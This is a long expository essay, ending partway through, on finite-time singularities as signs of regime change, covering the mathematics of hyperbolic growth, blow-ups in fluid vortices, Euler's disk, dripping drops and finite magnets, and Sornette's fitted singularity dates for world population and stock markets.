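# Finite-time singularities as signals of regime change rather than literal infinities

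## What a finite-time singularity is and what a limit does to it

A finite-time singularity, or blow-up, occurs when a quantity in a mathematical model, or its rate of change, becomes infinite at a finite time, called the critical time, t_c. Physicists find blow-ups in the equations for flowing liquids, collapsing stars and spreading cracks. Equations with blow-ups also fit long stretches of world population history and some stock-market bubbles, and several researchers now use them to describe AI systems that help build better AI systems.

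Nobody expects infinitely many people or an infinitely capable machine, so the dispute is over whether the date at which the model reaches infinity means anything. Physicists usually read it as a deadline by which the model must have failed and some other behaviour must have taken over. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies earthquakes and financial crashes, applies the same reading to populations and markets. Sceptics reply that the date may come from the choice of curve, and that a different curve through the same data might have no such date. Both sides start from the same mathematics, much of which can be understood using only the idea of a doubling time.

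### Doubling times

A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A quantity that grows exponentially gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, contrasts a virus whose carriers double every week with the world economy, which over the very long run has doubled faster as it got bigger. The economy's latest doubling took the 19 years to 2019, and the early ones must have taken millennia.

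Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, give the example of a population of two that starts out growing at 2% a year and takes 34.65 years to double. The growth rate doubles whenever the population does, so the second doubling happens at 4% and takes 17.33 years, the third takes 8.66 years, and the tenth takes about 25 days. The waiting times add up to 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), and the sum in the brackets is exactly two. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 69.3 years, and the arithmetic gives no population for year 70. Sornette and Cauwels compare this to Zeno's arrow, which has to cover half the distance to its target, then half of what remains, and so on, yet still arrives.

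The population's growth rate rises in jumps and stays constant between them. If it rose smoothly with the population instead, the doublings would come sooner. Solving the equation for hyperbolic growth shows that the first would take 25 years, the second 12.5, and all the doublings together 50.

### Solving the equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts all three kinds of growth into one equation, in which the rate of change is a constant times some power of the current size. An exponent of zero gives linear growth and an exponent of one gives exponential growth. Anything above one gives a hyperbola. Writing the exponent as 1 + δ, so that δ (the excess exponent) measures how far it lies above one, the equation is

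dx/dt = k·x^(1+δ)

To solve it, first collect everything that involves x on one side:

x^(−1−δ) dx = k dt

Then add up both sides from the start, where the time is zero and the size is x0, to a later time t:

(x0^(−δ) − x^(−δ)) / δ = k·t

Rearranging to isolate x gives

x^(−δ) = x0^(−δ) · (1 − k·δ·x0^δ·t)

and raising both sides to the power −1/δ gives the solution:

x(t) = x0·(1 − t/t_c)^(−1/δ), with t_c = 1/(k·δ·x0^δ)

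As t approaches t_c the bracket shrinks to zero, and because the bracket carries a negative power, x grows past every finite value. (Anyone comparing this with Sammis and Sornette, in *Positive Feedback, Memory and the Predictability of Earthquakes*, will find the excess exponent on top of the fraction for t_c there. That is a misprint.)

In the formula for t_c, k·x0^δ is the percentage growth rate at the start. The critical time is therefore 1/(δr), where r is that starting growth rate. The same expression gives the time left at any later moment if r is the growth rate at that moment.

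Take the population of two again, growing at 2% a year at the start, with δ = 1. Then k is 0.01, the critical time is 1/(1 × 0.02) = 50 years, and x(t) = 2/(1 − t/50). Linear and exponential growth with the same starting size and the same initial speed look like this beside it:

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic (δ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4 |
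| 40 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 49 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 100 |
| 49.9 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 5.4 | no value |

Each doubling takes 2^(−δ) times as long as the one before, which is half as long when δ = 1, as in the example. For any δ above zero, this ratio is below one and the doubling times have a finite sum. When δ = 0, every doubling takes the same time and the growth is exponential. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that a growth rate that rises with an arbitrarily small positive power of the size is enough for a finite-time singularity.

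The method does not depend on the power law. For any rule of the form dx/dt = f(x), the time needed to climb a small step is the height of the step divided by the speed, and adding up the steps gives the time to reach any level:

t = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x0 up to that level

If the integral has a finite value as the level goes to infinity, it gives the critical time; otherwise there is no blow-up. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) sets out this test, as does Ord. A few rules produce faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call this a "Type I" growth explosion and reserve "Type II" for infinite output in finite time.

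### A date that moves

The critical time for dx/dt = 0.01·x² depends on the starting population and does not appear in the equation itself. A starting population of two gives 50 years, and four gives 25. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) says that the critical time "emerges apparently out of nowhere", and Johansen and Sornette use the mathematicians' term, a "movable" singularity.

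The rule dx/dt = x/(50 − t) has a fixed singularity rather than a movable one. It produces exactly the same curve from a starting value of two, but the equation itself contains the date, so every starting value blows up in year 50. A disturbance changes the date of a movable singularity. If an epidemic in year 25 cuts the population of the example from four back to its starting value of two, the blow-up moves from year 50 to year 75. So a critical time estimated from data is a forecast that assumes both that the equation is right and that no further shocks occur.

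A shock to the population moves the date of the singularity by an amount that depends on δ. Halving the population multiplies the time remaining by 2^δ, so the time doubles when δ = 1 but grows by only about 3.5% when δ = 0.05.

### When only the rate becomes infinite

In the examples so far the quantity itself becomes infinite, but in some equations it stays finite and only its speed diverges. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, discusses this behavior, called "quenching", alongside ordinary blow-up. The standard example is dx/dt = 1/(1 − x). Starting from zero, the solution is x = 1 − √(1 − 2t). As t approaches 1/2, x approaches 1 while its speed, 1/√(1 − 2t), grows without bound, and the solution ends at t = 1/2.

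Johansen and Sornette give the example of a population that grows as dp/dt = p²/(1 − t·p). Starting from 1, it reaches about 2.72 at time 0.368, when its growth rate diverges. Sammis and Sornette describe the build-up of intermediate-sized earthquakes before a large one with a similar curve, A + B·(t_c − t)^m, where B is negative and m is about 0.3. The running total ends at the finite value A with a vertical slope. Stock prices in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* also follow this pattern and remain finite at the critical time.

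In such a model, the quantity never reaches a ceiling that lies above A, so the limit has to act on the speed instead. The rest of this section covers the case where the quantity itself diverges, which is harder to believe and is what models of explosive growth usually produce.

### Putting in a limit

Suppose something outside the model stops the growth when x has reached M times its starting level. It might be a shortage of food or of chips, or some physical ceiling. The general name for it is a cutoff. Setting x(t) = M·x0 in the solution gives

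1 − t/t_c = M^(−δ)

The left-hand side is the fraction of the time to t_c that remains when growth hits the limit. For a limit at a million times the starting level, that fraction is one millionth if δ = 1 and one half if δ = 0.05.

By then the growth rate has also risen by a factor of M^δ, so half the time is left when the growth rate has doubled, and a millionth of the time is left when it has risen a millionfold. The table shows both effects for a quantity that starts out growing at 2% a year.

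| δ | Critical time | Time left at 1,000 times the start | Time left at 1,000,000 times the start | Yearly growth rate at 1,000,000 times the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 years | 18 days | 26 minutes | 2,000,000% |
| 0.5 | 100 years | 3.2 years | 37 days | 2,000% |
| 0.2 | 250 years | 63 years | 16 years | 32% |
| 0.1 | 500 years | 251 years | 126 years | 8% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 years | 708 years | 501 years | 4% |

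In the top row, growth reaches the ceiling within three weeks of year 50, whether the ceiling is a thousand or a million times the starting value. So someone who knew nothing about the ceiling could still use the critical time to predict when growth would end.

The bottom row is very different, although it too has a singularity in the strict sense. The quantity reaches a million times its starting level around year 499, and by then the growth rate has only risen from 2% to 4%. Over those roughly twenty doublings, the doubling time falls from 34 years to about 18. A plain exponential at 2.8% a year joins the same two end points, and the hyperbola never differs from it by more than a factor of about 3.3 over the millionfold rise. With noisy data, it would be easy to mistake one for the other. The critical time, year 1,000, comes five centuries after the model stops applying.

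The algebra also shows that weak divergences shade gradually into exponentials. The solution contains 1/(1 − t/t_c) raised to the power 1/δ, which is 20 when δ = 0.05 and 1,000 when δ = 0.001, one of the cases Ord lists. *Bubble, Critical Zone and the Crash of Royal Ahold*, a study of a Dutch supermarket group's growth and collapse, notes that the solution formally becomes an exponential when that exponent becomes infinite.

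They are also hard to date. At a starting rate of 2%, overestimating δ by 0.05 moves the critical time from year 1,000 to year 500 if the true value is 0.05, but only from year 50 to about year 48 if it is 1. Ord warns of a related problem with AI, where the long-run behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences and the available measurements are rough.

The calculation above assumes that growth is unaffected until it reaches the limit, but real limits mostly slow growth gradually. Ord includes such a limit by subtracting a second term from the equation, which is tiny at first and equals the growth term at the ceiling. For the example with δ = 1, the equation could be dx/dt = k·x² − k·x³/K, with the ceiling K at a million times the starting population. The second term reaches 1% of the growth term about forty hours before the critical time at year 50. The population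 passes half its ceiling about five hours after the critical time, and comes within 1% of the ceiling less than three hours later. So the simple equation does go wrong before the critical time, as stated earlier, but the population can level off slightly after it.

A limit can also apply to how fast a quantity grows rather than to its level. Ord points out that a cap on the percentage growth rate turns the hyperbola into an exponential, and a cap on the absolute speed turns it into a straight line. In either case, growth continues past the critical time, and nothing special happens there.

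### Is the limit above or below the level that matters?

For any model of this kind, we still need to ask what we can learn about the real system from its singular date, and whether the limit lies above or below the level at which the outcome is already extreme. The table partly answers the first question, since the singular date can be a close estimate of when the acceleration ends only if the divergence is strong.

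The answer to the second question depends on whether the ceiling M is above L, the level at which the outcome counts as extreme, with both measured as multiples of the starting level. If M is larger than L, the extreme outcome happens at time t_c·(1 − L^(−δ)), even though the quantity never becomes infinite. If M is smaller than L, the extreme outcome does not happen, even though the equation diverges. With δ = 1, initial growth of 2% a year and L = 1,000, the critical time is year 50 whatever the ceiling. With a ceiling of a million, the extreme outcome happens 18 days before the critical time. With a ceiling of 100, growth ends six months before the critical time and the extreme outcome never happens. The singular date is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether the extreme outcome will happen.

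The fact that a model predicts an infinity is a weak objection to its forecast of explosive growth. Ord replies that a hyperbola will probably stop being a good model at an earlier time than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower height. In the worked example, a ceiling at a million times the starting value stops the hyperbola in year 50, while an exponential that starts at the same 2% growth rate reaches the same ceiling in year 691. The objection does succeed against anyone who uses the infinity as evidence of how far growth will go, because the equation contains no information about the ceiling, M.

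Sometimes the threshold that matters is a growth rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), addresses the objection about infinite output and discusses growth of 30% a year as the extreme case. For growth to rise fifteenfold, from 2% to 30%, the economy must grow by a factor of 15^(1/δ). That factor is 15 for δ = 1 and 225 for δ = 0.5. For δ = 0.05 it is about 3 × 10^23, and it is hard to think of a limit on a real economy that would not intervene first. Whether growth can reach 30% therefore depends on δ as well as on the limit, and both have to be estimated from evidence about the system in question.

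## In physics, a blow-up shows where the equations stop describing matter

Physics is the best place to check what a predicted singular time means for a real system, because experimenters can watch the system approach that time, see what happens, and repeat the run with a different liquid or a heavier disk. The equations for a collapsing vortex, a spinning disk and a dripping tap all blow up, and in each case researchers have a good idea of which assumption fails first and at what scale.

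### A vortex with no top speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of a fluid. They give the parcel's acceleration from the pressure, viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and any outside force acting on it. The standard version treats the fluid as a continuum, with a definite velocity at every point however small the scale, and as incompressible, so a parcel can change its shape but not its volume. Viscosity evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parcels. For most of a century, mathematicians did not know whether it always does so fast enough to keep the speed finite in three dimensions.

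OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (September 2026) proves that for every positive viscosity, some smooth outside force drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time, while the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and mathematicians have formally checked it in the programming language Lean. Lei and Ren's *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) has since given a simpler, self-contained proof.

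The flow is a shrinking vortex. Fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and escapes along it. The inflow carries angular momentum to smaller radii, which speeds up the rotation, while viscosity carries some of that momentum back out. Writing τ for the time left before the singularity, OpenAI gives these scaling laws for the core of the vortex:

radius ∝ τ^(1/2), height ∝ τ^(1/2−h), speed ∝ τ^(−1/2−h)

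Here h is a fixed positive number below 1/100. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and its fluid moves slightly more than ten times as fast. Conservation of energy does not prevent this, because the volume of the core shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows, so the energy in the core goes to zero as τ^(1/2−3h).

Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and then define the force as whatever makes the equation balance, but normally that force blows up too. In OpenAI's vortex, the basic flow would need an unbounded force in a ring around the core. The proof adds small oscillating pulses to the ring, which draw energy from the vortex's shear and transport momentum. Their combined effect cancels the diverging part of the force, leaving a smooth force.

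The Navier-Stokes blow-up depends on a very peculiar force. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) points out that this force is smooth but not analytic, so a power series cannot represent it around the singular point. Several specialists thought this made the result a poor guide to fluids. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reported in September that three mathematicians had proved the method could never work without a contrived force, and that some researchers were wondering whether the equations blow up only under an external force.

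In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, proved that the three-dimensional equations can blow up with no outside force, so the infinity comes from the equations themselves. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their strategy of numerically building an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then using rigorous estimates to turn it into an exact solution. The proof has a Lean formalization, though on 20 November the written version still needed work before it would read like a professional paper.

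A blow-up in the equations would not mean that water can move infinitely fast. The equations allow any speed because they treat the fluid as incompressible, which in effect makes its speed of sound infinite, so the flow can never be faster than sound. They also allow the pressure at the centre of the vortex to fall below zero without limit, because only differences in pressure accelerate the fluid. Real water forms bubbles of vapour (cavitation) when its pressure drops too far, and real air compresses.

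Duraiswami (2026), in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, worked out which of these happens first. The calculation starts with fluid circling at 1 metre per second, one centimetre from the axis, and follows the collapse inwards. In water, once the core has shrunk to a radius of 0.6 to 1 millimetre and the fluid is moving at 10 to 17 metres per second, the pressure on the axis has dropped by a full atmosphere and the water there starts to cavitate. By then, friction has warmed the water by only about a hundredth of a degree. In air, the fluid reaches the speed of sound, 340 metres per second, at a radius of about 30 micrometres, and a shock forms.

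These are order-of-magnitude estimates from a four-day study, but errors in them would hardly change the conclusion for water, because a molecule is a few million times smaller than the core when the first bubble appears. The margin is much narrower in air. Duraiswami estimates that molecular graininess first appears at about 7 micrometres, so for a vortex with a hundredth of the initial circulation, the continuum description would probably fail before the flow reached the speed of sound.

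The exponent h, which distinguishes the proof's vortex from an ordinary collapsing swirl, would also have had very little effect by then. It enters through a factor of τ^(−h), which has grown by only 5% when the water cavitates and 12% when the air reaches the speed of sound. Building the forced flow looks hopeless anyway, because in Duraiswami's reconstruction the ring of pulses has to extend to about ten billion times the radius of the core, or about 10,000 kilometres for a one-millimetre core.

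What happens next depends on the fluid. In water, the vortex acquires a core of vapour, which the original equations do not describe. In air, equations for compressible flow take over, and these have their own near-singularity, the shock. According to *Lecture notes in fluid mechanics* (2014), all fluid equations break down at the scale of the mean free path, the distance a molecule travels between collisions. A shock is typically about that thick. Eggers explains in *Hydrodynamic Singularities* that this thickness rarely matters because the energy lost inside the shock stays finite as its width goes to zero, so on larger scales the flow is the same as if the shock were infinitely thin.

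Engineers were mostly unmoved by the September proof. Florian Schaefer of New York University told Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, that the equations have "a certain regime of validity", and that their flaws are harmless as long as the approximation is good enough within it. Physicists had long asked where that regime ends. Rauh, in *Remarks on unsolved basic problems of the Navier–Stokes equations*, examined whether the length scales produced by a finite-time singularity are compatible with the continuum assumption behind the equations.

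Leaving out viscosity altogether gives the Euler equations for a frictionless fluid. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* proves that these blow up without any force, and Tao lists a second proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu. Every ordinary liquid has some viscosity, so the blow-up may reflect its omission more than the behaviour of real fluids. Eggers, writing when the Euler blow-up was still a conjecture, classed it with the singularities that are artefacts of neglecting an effect like viscosity, and saw no direct correspondence between them and real flows.

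### Euler's disk

Euler's disk is a heavy metal disk that a player spins on its edge on a smooth, slightly curved base. As it sinks towards the horizontal, it rolls around its rim faster and faster, with a rising hum, and then stops abruptly. Sornette also uses it as an analogy for populations and markets. Keith Moffatt, a fluid dynamicist at Cambridge, published a short analysis of the disk in *Nature* in 2000.

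For a disk of mass m and radius R, tilted at a small angle θ to the table, the contact point runs around the rim at the rate

Ω = 2·√(g/(Rθ))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The flatter the disk lies, the faster it rolls. Its energy, potential and kinetic together, is (3/2)·m·g·R·θ, so the energy falls to zero as the rolling rate goes to infinity. Moffatt assumed that the disk loses this energy by shearing the thin wedge of air beneath it. *Air Drag Controls the Finite-Time Singularity of Euler's Disk* (2026) quotes the resulting rate of loss as π·η·g·R²/θ², where η is the viscosity of air. Setting the fall in energy equal to the loss gives

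θ²·dθ/dt = −2πηR/(3m)

and integrating up to the moment t_c at which the tilt reaches zero gives

θ³ = (2πηR/m)·(t_c − t)

The tilt therefore shrinks as the cube root of the time left, and the rolling rate grows as (t_c − t)^(−1/6). For a 400-gram disk with a radius of 3.75 centimetres and a starting tilt of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the formula predicts that the motion ends after 94 seconds. *Student project* (2016) reports that Moffatt's own experiments gave settling times within 20% of the theoretical values.

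Moffatt also estimated when the theory must fail. According to the formula, the centre of the disk falls with increasing acceleration, which eventually exceeds g. The table cannot pull the disk down, so from that point the disk cannot keep rolling as the theory assumes, and it then drops flat and lies still. For the disk above, the acceleration reaches g about 1.5 milliseconds before t_c, when the centre has less than a tenth of a millimetre left to fall. The contact point is then going round about 100 times a second, compared with 16 at the start, so the rate that was supposed to become infinite has risen about sixfold when the theory fails.

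Experiments have challenged the role of air in Moffatt's theory. *Student project* describes tests by van den Engh and colleagues, who found no difference between air and vacuum during the settling phase. They also found similar settling times for rings, which trap hardly any air beneath them. *Rolling/Slipping Motion of Euler's Disk* measured how fast the tilt and the rolling rate change, and found both exponents too large for Moffatt's theory. Both results suggest that the disk loses energy mainly through rolling friction with the surface. *The Rolling Motion of a Disk on a Horizontal Plane* compares the two mechanisms and does not rule out air drag for smoother disks or very near the end of the motion.

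That last possibility now looks right. Under Moffatt's formula the loss to air grows as 1/θ², while a common model of rolling friction has a loss that grows only as 1/√θ. Each time the tilt falls to a quarter of its value, the first becomes sixteen times larger and the second merely doubles. However weak the air drag is at the start, it will overtake the friction if the disk rolls for long enough. *Imperfections, impacts, and the singularity of Euler's disk* (2017) cites a review by Leine which concluded that rolling friction probably governs the last few seconds and air drag only the last milliseconds. The 2026 experiments in *Air Drag Controls the Finite-Time Singularity of Euler's Disk* found the same order, with friction dominant earlier and a thin viscous layer of air dominant late. (The layer has its own scaling law. Bildsten's version of the air-drag theory, from 2002, replaces Moffatt's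 1/6 with 2/9.)

Most of the friction laws in this dispute still predict a singularity. *The Rolling Motion of a Disk on a Horizontal Plane* shows that the disk reaches one in finite time if the loss is proportional to any power of Ω greater than −2, which includes Moffatt's air drag (a power of 4) and the rolling friction above (a power of 1). *Imperfections, impacts, and the singularity of Euler's disk* notes that in some other models the energy approaches zero but never reaches it, so the motion has no final moment. The dispute does undermine attempts to infer the mechanism from the abrupt stop. The process that controls the end can be too weak to measure for most of the run, so a curve fitted to the earlier motion can describe the wrong process.

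### A drop breaks off

As a drop falls from a tap, a thin neck of liquid connects it to the water above. Surface tension squeezes the neck, producing a pressure inversely proportional to the neck's radius. As the neck thins, the rising pressure pushes liquid out harder, which thins the neck further. The radius reaches zero at a definite time, when the pressure and the curvature of the surface diverge.

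Eggers gives the scaling law for the final stage. If γ is the surface tension and η and ρ are now the viscosity and density of the liquid, then the radius at height z is

radius = (γ/η)·(t_c − t)·φ(ζ), with ζ = (z − z_c)·√(ρ/(η·(t_c − t)))

where z_c is the height of the break. The ratio γ/η is a speed, so the narrowest point closes at a constant rate. The function φ describes the shape of the neck, and it is the same for every such liquid, no matter how the drop started. Glycerol and oil differ in how fast they pinch and how long the neck is, but after rescaling the profiles coincide. (Water is thin enough that its viscosity matters only below about 14 nanometres. Until then its neck closes as the two-thirds power of the time left, which also ends in a singularity.)

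According to Eggers, the law fails at diameters between 10 and 100 nanometres, where short-range forces between molecules come into play, and below that the liquid no longer has a sharp surface for the equation to describe. Even before that, random thermal motion makes threads about a micrometre thick unstable, and smaller necks form on the main neck.

After the drop breaks, the Navier–Stokes equations apply again, now to two bodies of liquid whose new surfaces snap back from the break. Eggers explains why the new motion does not depend on the thickness at which the thread gave way. The last stage is so small and so brief that the liquid a short distance away hardly moves while it happens. The flow there just before the break therefore serves as the boundary condition for the flow just after it, and this completely determines the new solution. On any scale much larger than the molecular one,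 the way the thread parted quickly stops affecting the motion.

This is the strongest example for reading a singularity as a change of regime. The theory is wrong at the singular point, but it correctly predicts when and where the break happens and how the motion continues afterward.

### Magnets of finite size

The same pattern appears with temperature instead of time. A magnet loses its magnetism at a critical temperature. As the temperature approaches that point, patches of aligned atoms grow. In the theory of an infinitely large magnet, the patches' typical size (the correlation length) and the magnet's response to a weak outside field both diverge there.

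A real magnet has a finite number of atoms. Its thermodynamic properties come from a sum over the arrangements of those atoms, and for a standard model magnet this is a finite sum of smooth terms, so nothing in it can become infinite. What happens instead is that the patches grow until they are as large as the sample. The peak in the magnet's response stays finite and has a rounded top. Michael Fisher and Michael Barber worked out a theory of this rounding in 1972. If the sample is L atoms across and the correlation length diverges as the distance from the critical temperature to the power −ν, the rounding sets in at a fractional distance of about

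L^(−1/ν)

For the simplest three-dimensional magnets, ν is about 0.63. If the critical temperature is 1,000 kelvin, the peak for a grain 100 atoms across is rounded over roughly 0.7 of a degree, which is easy to measure. In a one-centimetre crystal, about 30 million atoms across, the rounding covers around a billionth of a degree, which no ordinary experiment would detect. The formula has the same form as the one for a ceiling on hyperbolic growth, M^(−δ), with the sample size as the ceiling M and 1/ν as the excess exponent δ.

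Philosophers disagree about what this means for the infinite theory. Robert Batterman, in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* (2005), argues that the infinity is indispensable to explaining why systems with quite different molecules behave alike, such as why a fluid and a magnet share the same critical exponents, or why so many liquids pinch off in the same shape. A complete molecular account of one drop would show why it broke, but not why the molecular details make no difference. In his view, the mathematics that shows this works only in the singular limit.

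Jeremy Butterfield, in *Less is Different* (2011), accepts that the infinite limit is useful but holds that the striking behaviour appears before the limit is reached. He illustrates this with a line that climbs from −1 to 1 over an interval that shrinks as N grows. The line is continuous for every finite N and becomes a sudden step only at the limit, which makes the limit look like the source of something new. But when N is a million, the line is already steep enough to be a step for every practical purpose. Butterfield thinks the same of boiling water and magnets. Real samples have a large but finite N, and the infinite theory is a convenient approximation to them.

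Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Batterman has a point about universality, since physicists calculate shared exponents like 0.63 by taking the limit. But Butterfield's view seems to be enough for prediction. Thermometers and cameras only record finite systems, and Eggers attributes the forgetting to a property of finite threads, whose last stage is small and fast compared with everything around it. Butterfield's view also requires the steep behaviour to appear before the real system's physical limits intervene, which can be checked. A magnet of a few dozen atoms has no recognisable transition, and a growth process with δ = 0.05 and a low ceiling has no recognisable explosion, even though the idealised equations for both contain an infinity.

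### What the singular point predicts

The vortex, the disk and the drop all pass that test comfortably. Treating the diverging quantity in each as hyperbolic growth, with the excess exponent δ from its scaling law, gives the share of the countdown that is left when the theory fails:

| System | What diverges | Rise before the theory fails | δ | Share of the time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
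| Vortex in water | Speed | 10 to 17 times | about 2 | 0.3% to 1% |
| Vortex in air | Speed | 340 times | about 2 | 0.001% |
| Euler's disk with Moffatt's air drag | Rolling rate | 6 times | 6 | 0.0015% |
| Neck of a syrupy liquid, from 0.1 mm to 100 nm | Curvature | 1,000 times | 1 | 0.1% |

The singular time predicts when the old behaviour ends with an error of 1% of the countdown or much less, but it is a poor guide to the size of the rise. The disk has the largest δ in the table and the smallest rise. The accuracy in timing comes from the strong divergences, which physicists can derive from known forces or measure in repeated runs. Some infinities, such as the one at the horizon of a black hole, come from a poor choice of coordinates rather than a failure of the equations.

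A singular time does not identify the effect that ends the growth either. The equations for incompressible flow do not include vapour, for example, so the estimates above needed separate facts, such as the pressure at which water cavitates or the fact that a table cannot pull on a disk. In the vortex and the disk, a more ordinary effect ends the growth long before molecules matter, and guessing that the smallest scale sets the limit can easily be wrong. Eggers gives the example of two rollers turning in opposite directions under the surface of a very viscous liquid. At a certain speed the surface seems to form a perfectly sharp cusp. Its discoverers suggested that some microscopic length must blunt the tip. Jeong and Moffatt then solved the flow exactly and found that the tip has a finite radius, but one that is exponentially small and, under realistic conditions, far below any physical size.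 Eggers suspects that the real limit is the air above the liquid, which the motion of the rollers drags into the narrowing gap until its pressure holds the gap open. At much higher speeds, a thin sheet of air shoots down from the cusp into the liquid.

Whether the singularity also determines what happens next depends on how much the microscopic details affect the rest of the system. They hardly affect the liquid on either side of a broken neck, or the flow on either side of a shock. The disk has used up its energy, so it lies flat. In a cavitating vortex, the original equations cannot predict what happens next, because the bubble's growth depends on the properties of the vapour and on the tiny nuclei from which bubbles start. Sometimes the missing details control the whole motion. When a drop of liquid spreads over a table, the standard equations give an infinite rate of energy loss at its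 moving edge. Eggers notes that, taken at face value, they predict that the drop cannot spread, although real drops do.

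## Sornette's view that blow-ups in populations and markets announce a change of regime

Nobody has equations for populations or share prices as well founded as those for water, so a critical time for either has to be estimated by fitting a curve to past data. Didier Sornette has long argued that such a date still means what it does in physics. In 2001, he and Anders Johansen applied this idea to all of recorded history and concluded that world population, world output and stock prices were heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", and that friction and the finite size of the Earth smooth them out before they are reached.

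### Feedback between people, capital and technology

Their argument starts from the logistic equation, the standard model of a population with limited resources:

dp/dt = r·p·(K − p)

Here p is the population, r is now a constant, and K is the carrying capacity, the number of people the environment can support. If K is fixed, growth slows as p approaches it. But people raise the carrying capacity by clearing land, inventing tools and developing vaccines. If K grows as p^δ with δ above one, it becomes much larger than p as the population grows. The subtraction then hardly matters, and the equation becomes the hyperbolic one, with a growth rate proportional to p^δ.

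The exponents that Johansen and Sornette later fitted to world population correspond to a δ of about 0.5 to 0.7, which does not satisfy this condition. With δ below one, the population eventually catches up with K and levels off. If the fits are right, the acceleration needs another explanation.

Their second model offers one. It has a stock of technology A and a stock of capital K (no longer the carrying capacity), with the number of workers held constant:

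dA/dt = b·A^θ·K^β

dK/dt = a·A^(1−α)·K^α

The exponents θ and β measure how much existing technology and capital, respectively, help research, α is between zero and one, and a and b are constants. When θ and α are both 1/2, technology and capital each grow as the square of time if the other stays fixed, which is slower than exponential growth.

Doubling A and K together doubles the rate at which capital accumulates, because the exponents in the second equation add up to one. It multiplies the rate of new research by 2^(θ+β). If θ + β is above one, research more than doubles, so the percentage growth rate of technology rises, which makes capital grow faster too. With β = 1, Johansen and Sornette's formulas give technology growing as (t_c − t)^(−6) and capital as (t_c − t)^(−4), so both reach infinity at the same moment, though neither would do so alone.

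They used this to explain why population and the economy seemed to share a critical time. The result is useful because someone who studies technology or capital separately could find only modest growth and miss the explosion. The model shows how an economy could have a singularity, but they did not measure θ or β, so it does not establish whether the real economy satisfies θ + β > 1.

### Fitting the date

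Johansen and Sornette analysed 18 estimates of world population between year 0 and 1998, a series for world output, and six stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. They preferred totals to the breakdowns by age and region that demographers normally use. They based this choice on an analogy with materials under stress, where the combined noise from all the small cracks predicts the final rupture better than a detailed study of any one crack.

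Fitting the hyperbola directly did not work well because many different curves, with different critical times, fitted almost equally well, a problem the paper calls "highly degenerate". So the authors chose a critical time first and checked whether the data fell on a straight line in a suitable logarithmic plot. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for output and the stock indices, and all of these dates gave acceptable fits. The paper counts the agreement between the series as evidence, but the authors themselves had chosen the date for world output and four of the six indices.

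Only three series gave usable results when the critical time, t_c, was free to vary. With the curve A + B·(t_c − t)^z, the best critical times were 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the Standard & Poor's index, all later than the headline date of 2052, which came from a more complicated curve.

### Oscillations that speed up

Johansen and Sornette noticed that the data wander above and below the smooth curve, and suspected that some of this wandering was a signal. They added a wave to the curve:

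p(t) = A + (t_c − t)^z · [B + C·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

The wave is called log-periodic because it is regular in the logarithm of the time left. In ordinary time, each cycle is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio. For world population this ratio was about 2.7, so if one peak came 270 years before the critical time, the next two would come about 100 and 37 years before it.

They added the extra term for two reasons. Similar waves appear in some physical singularities, such as the rupture of materials and the formation of black holes in certain models, and Sornette's group had reported them in stock prices before crashes. A wave that speeds up towards t_c also helps to estimate t_c. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* attributes the wave in markets to a contest between investors who follow trends and investors who buy when shares look cheap. Both groups act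 after a delay, so the price overshoots in each direction.

For population, adding the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous value and moved the best-fit critical time from 2078 to 2056. But the new curve has seven adjustable numbers instead of four, and there were only 18 or 19 data points. Johansen and Sornette say that A, B and C should not count as free parameters, because a simple calculation fixes them once the others are chosen. These three numbers still adapt to the data, however, which makes a good fit easier to get. With the fitted values, the wave completes fewer than four cycles in the whole two thousand years.

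Fitting the Dow required an even more flexible curve, with nine adjustable parameters. Johansen and Sornette rejected most of the fits because their parameters fell outside the ranges seen before earlier crashes. The remaining five gave critical times of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The errors of the top two differ by less than one part in ten thousand. The last two fit about 16% worse, though their dates fall on either side of the 2008 financial crisis.

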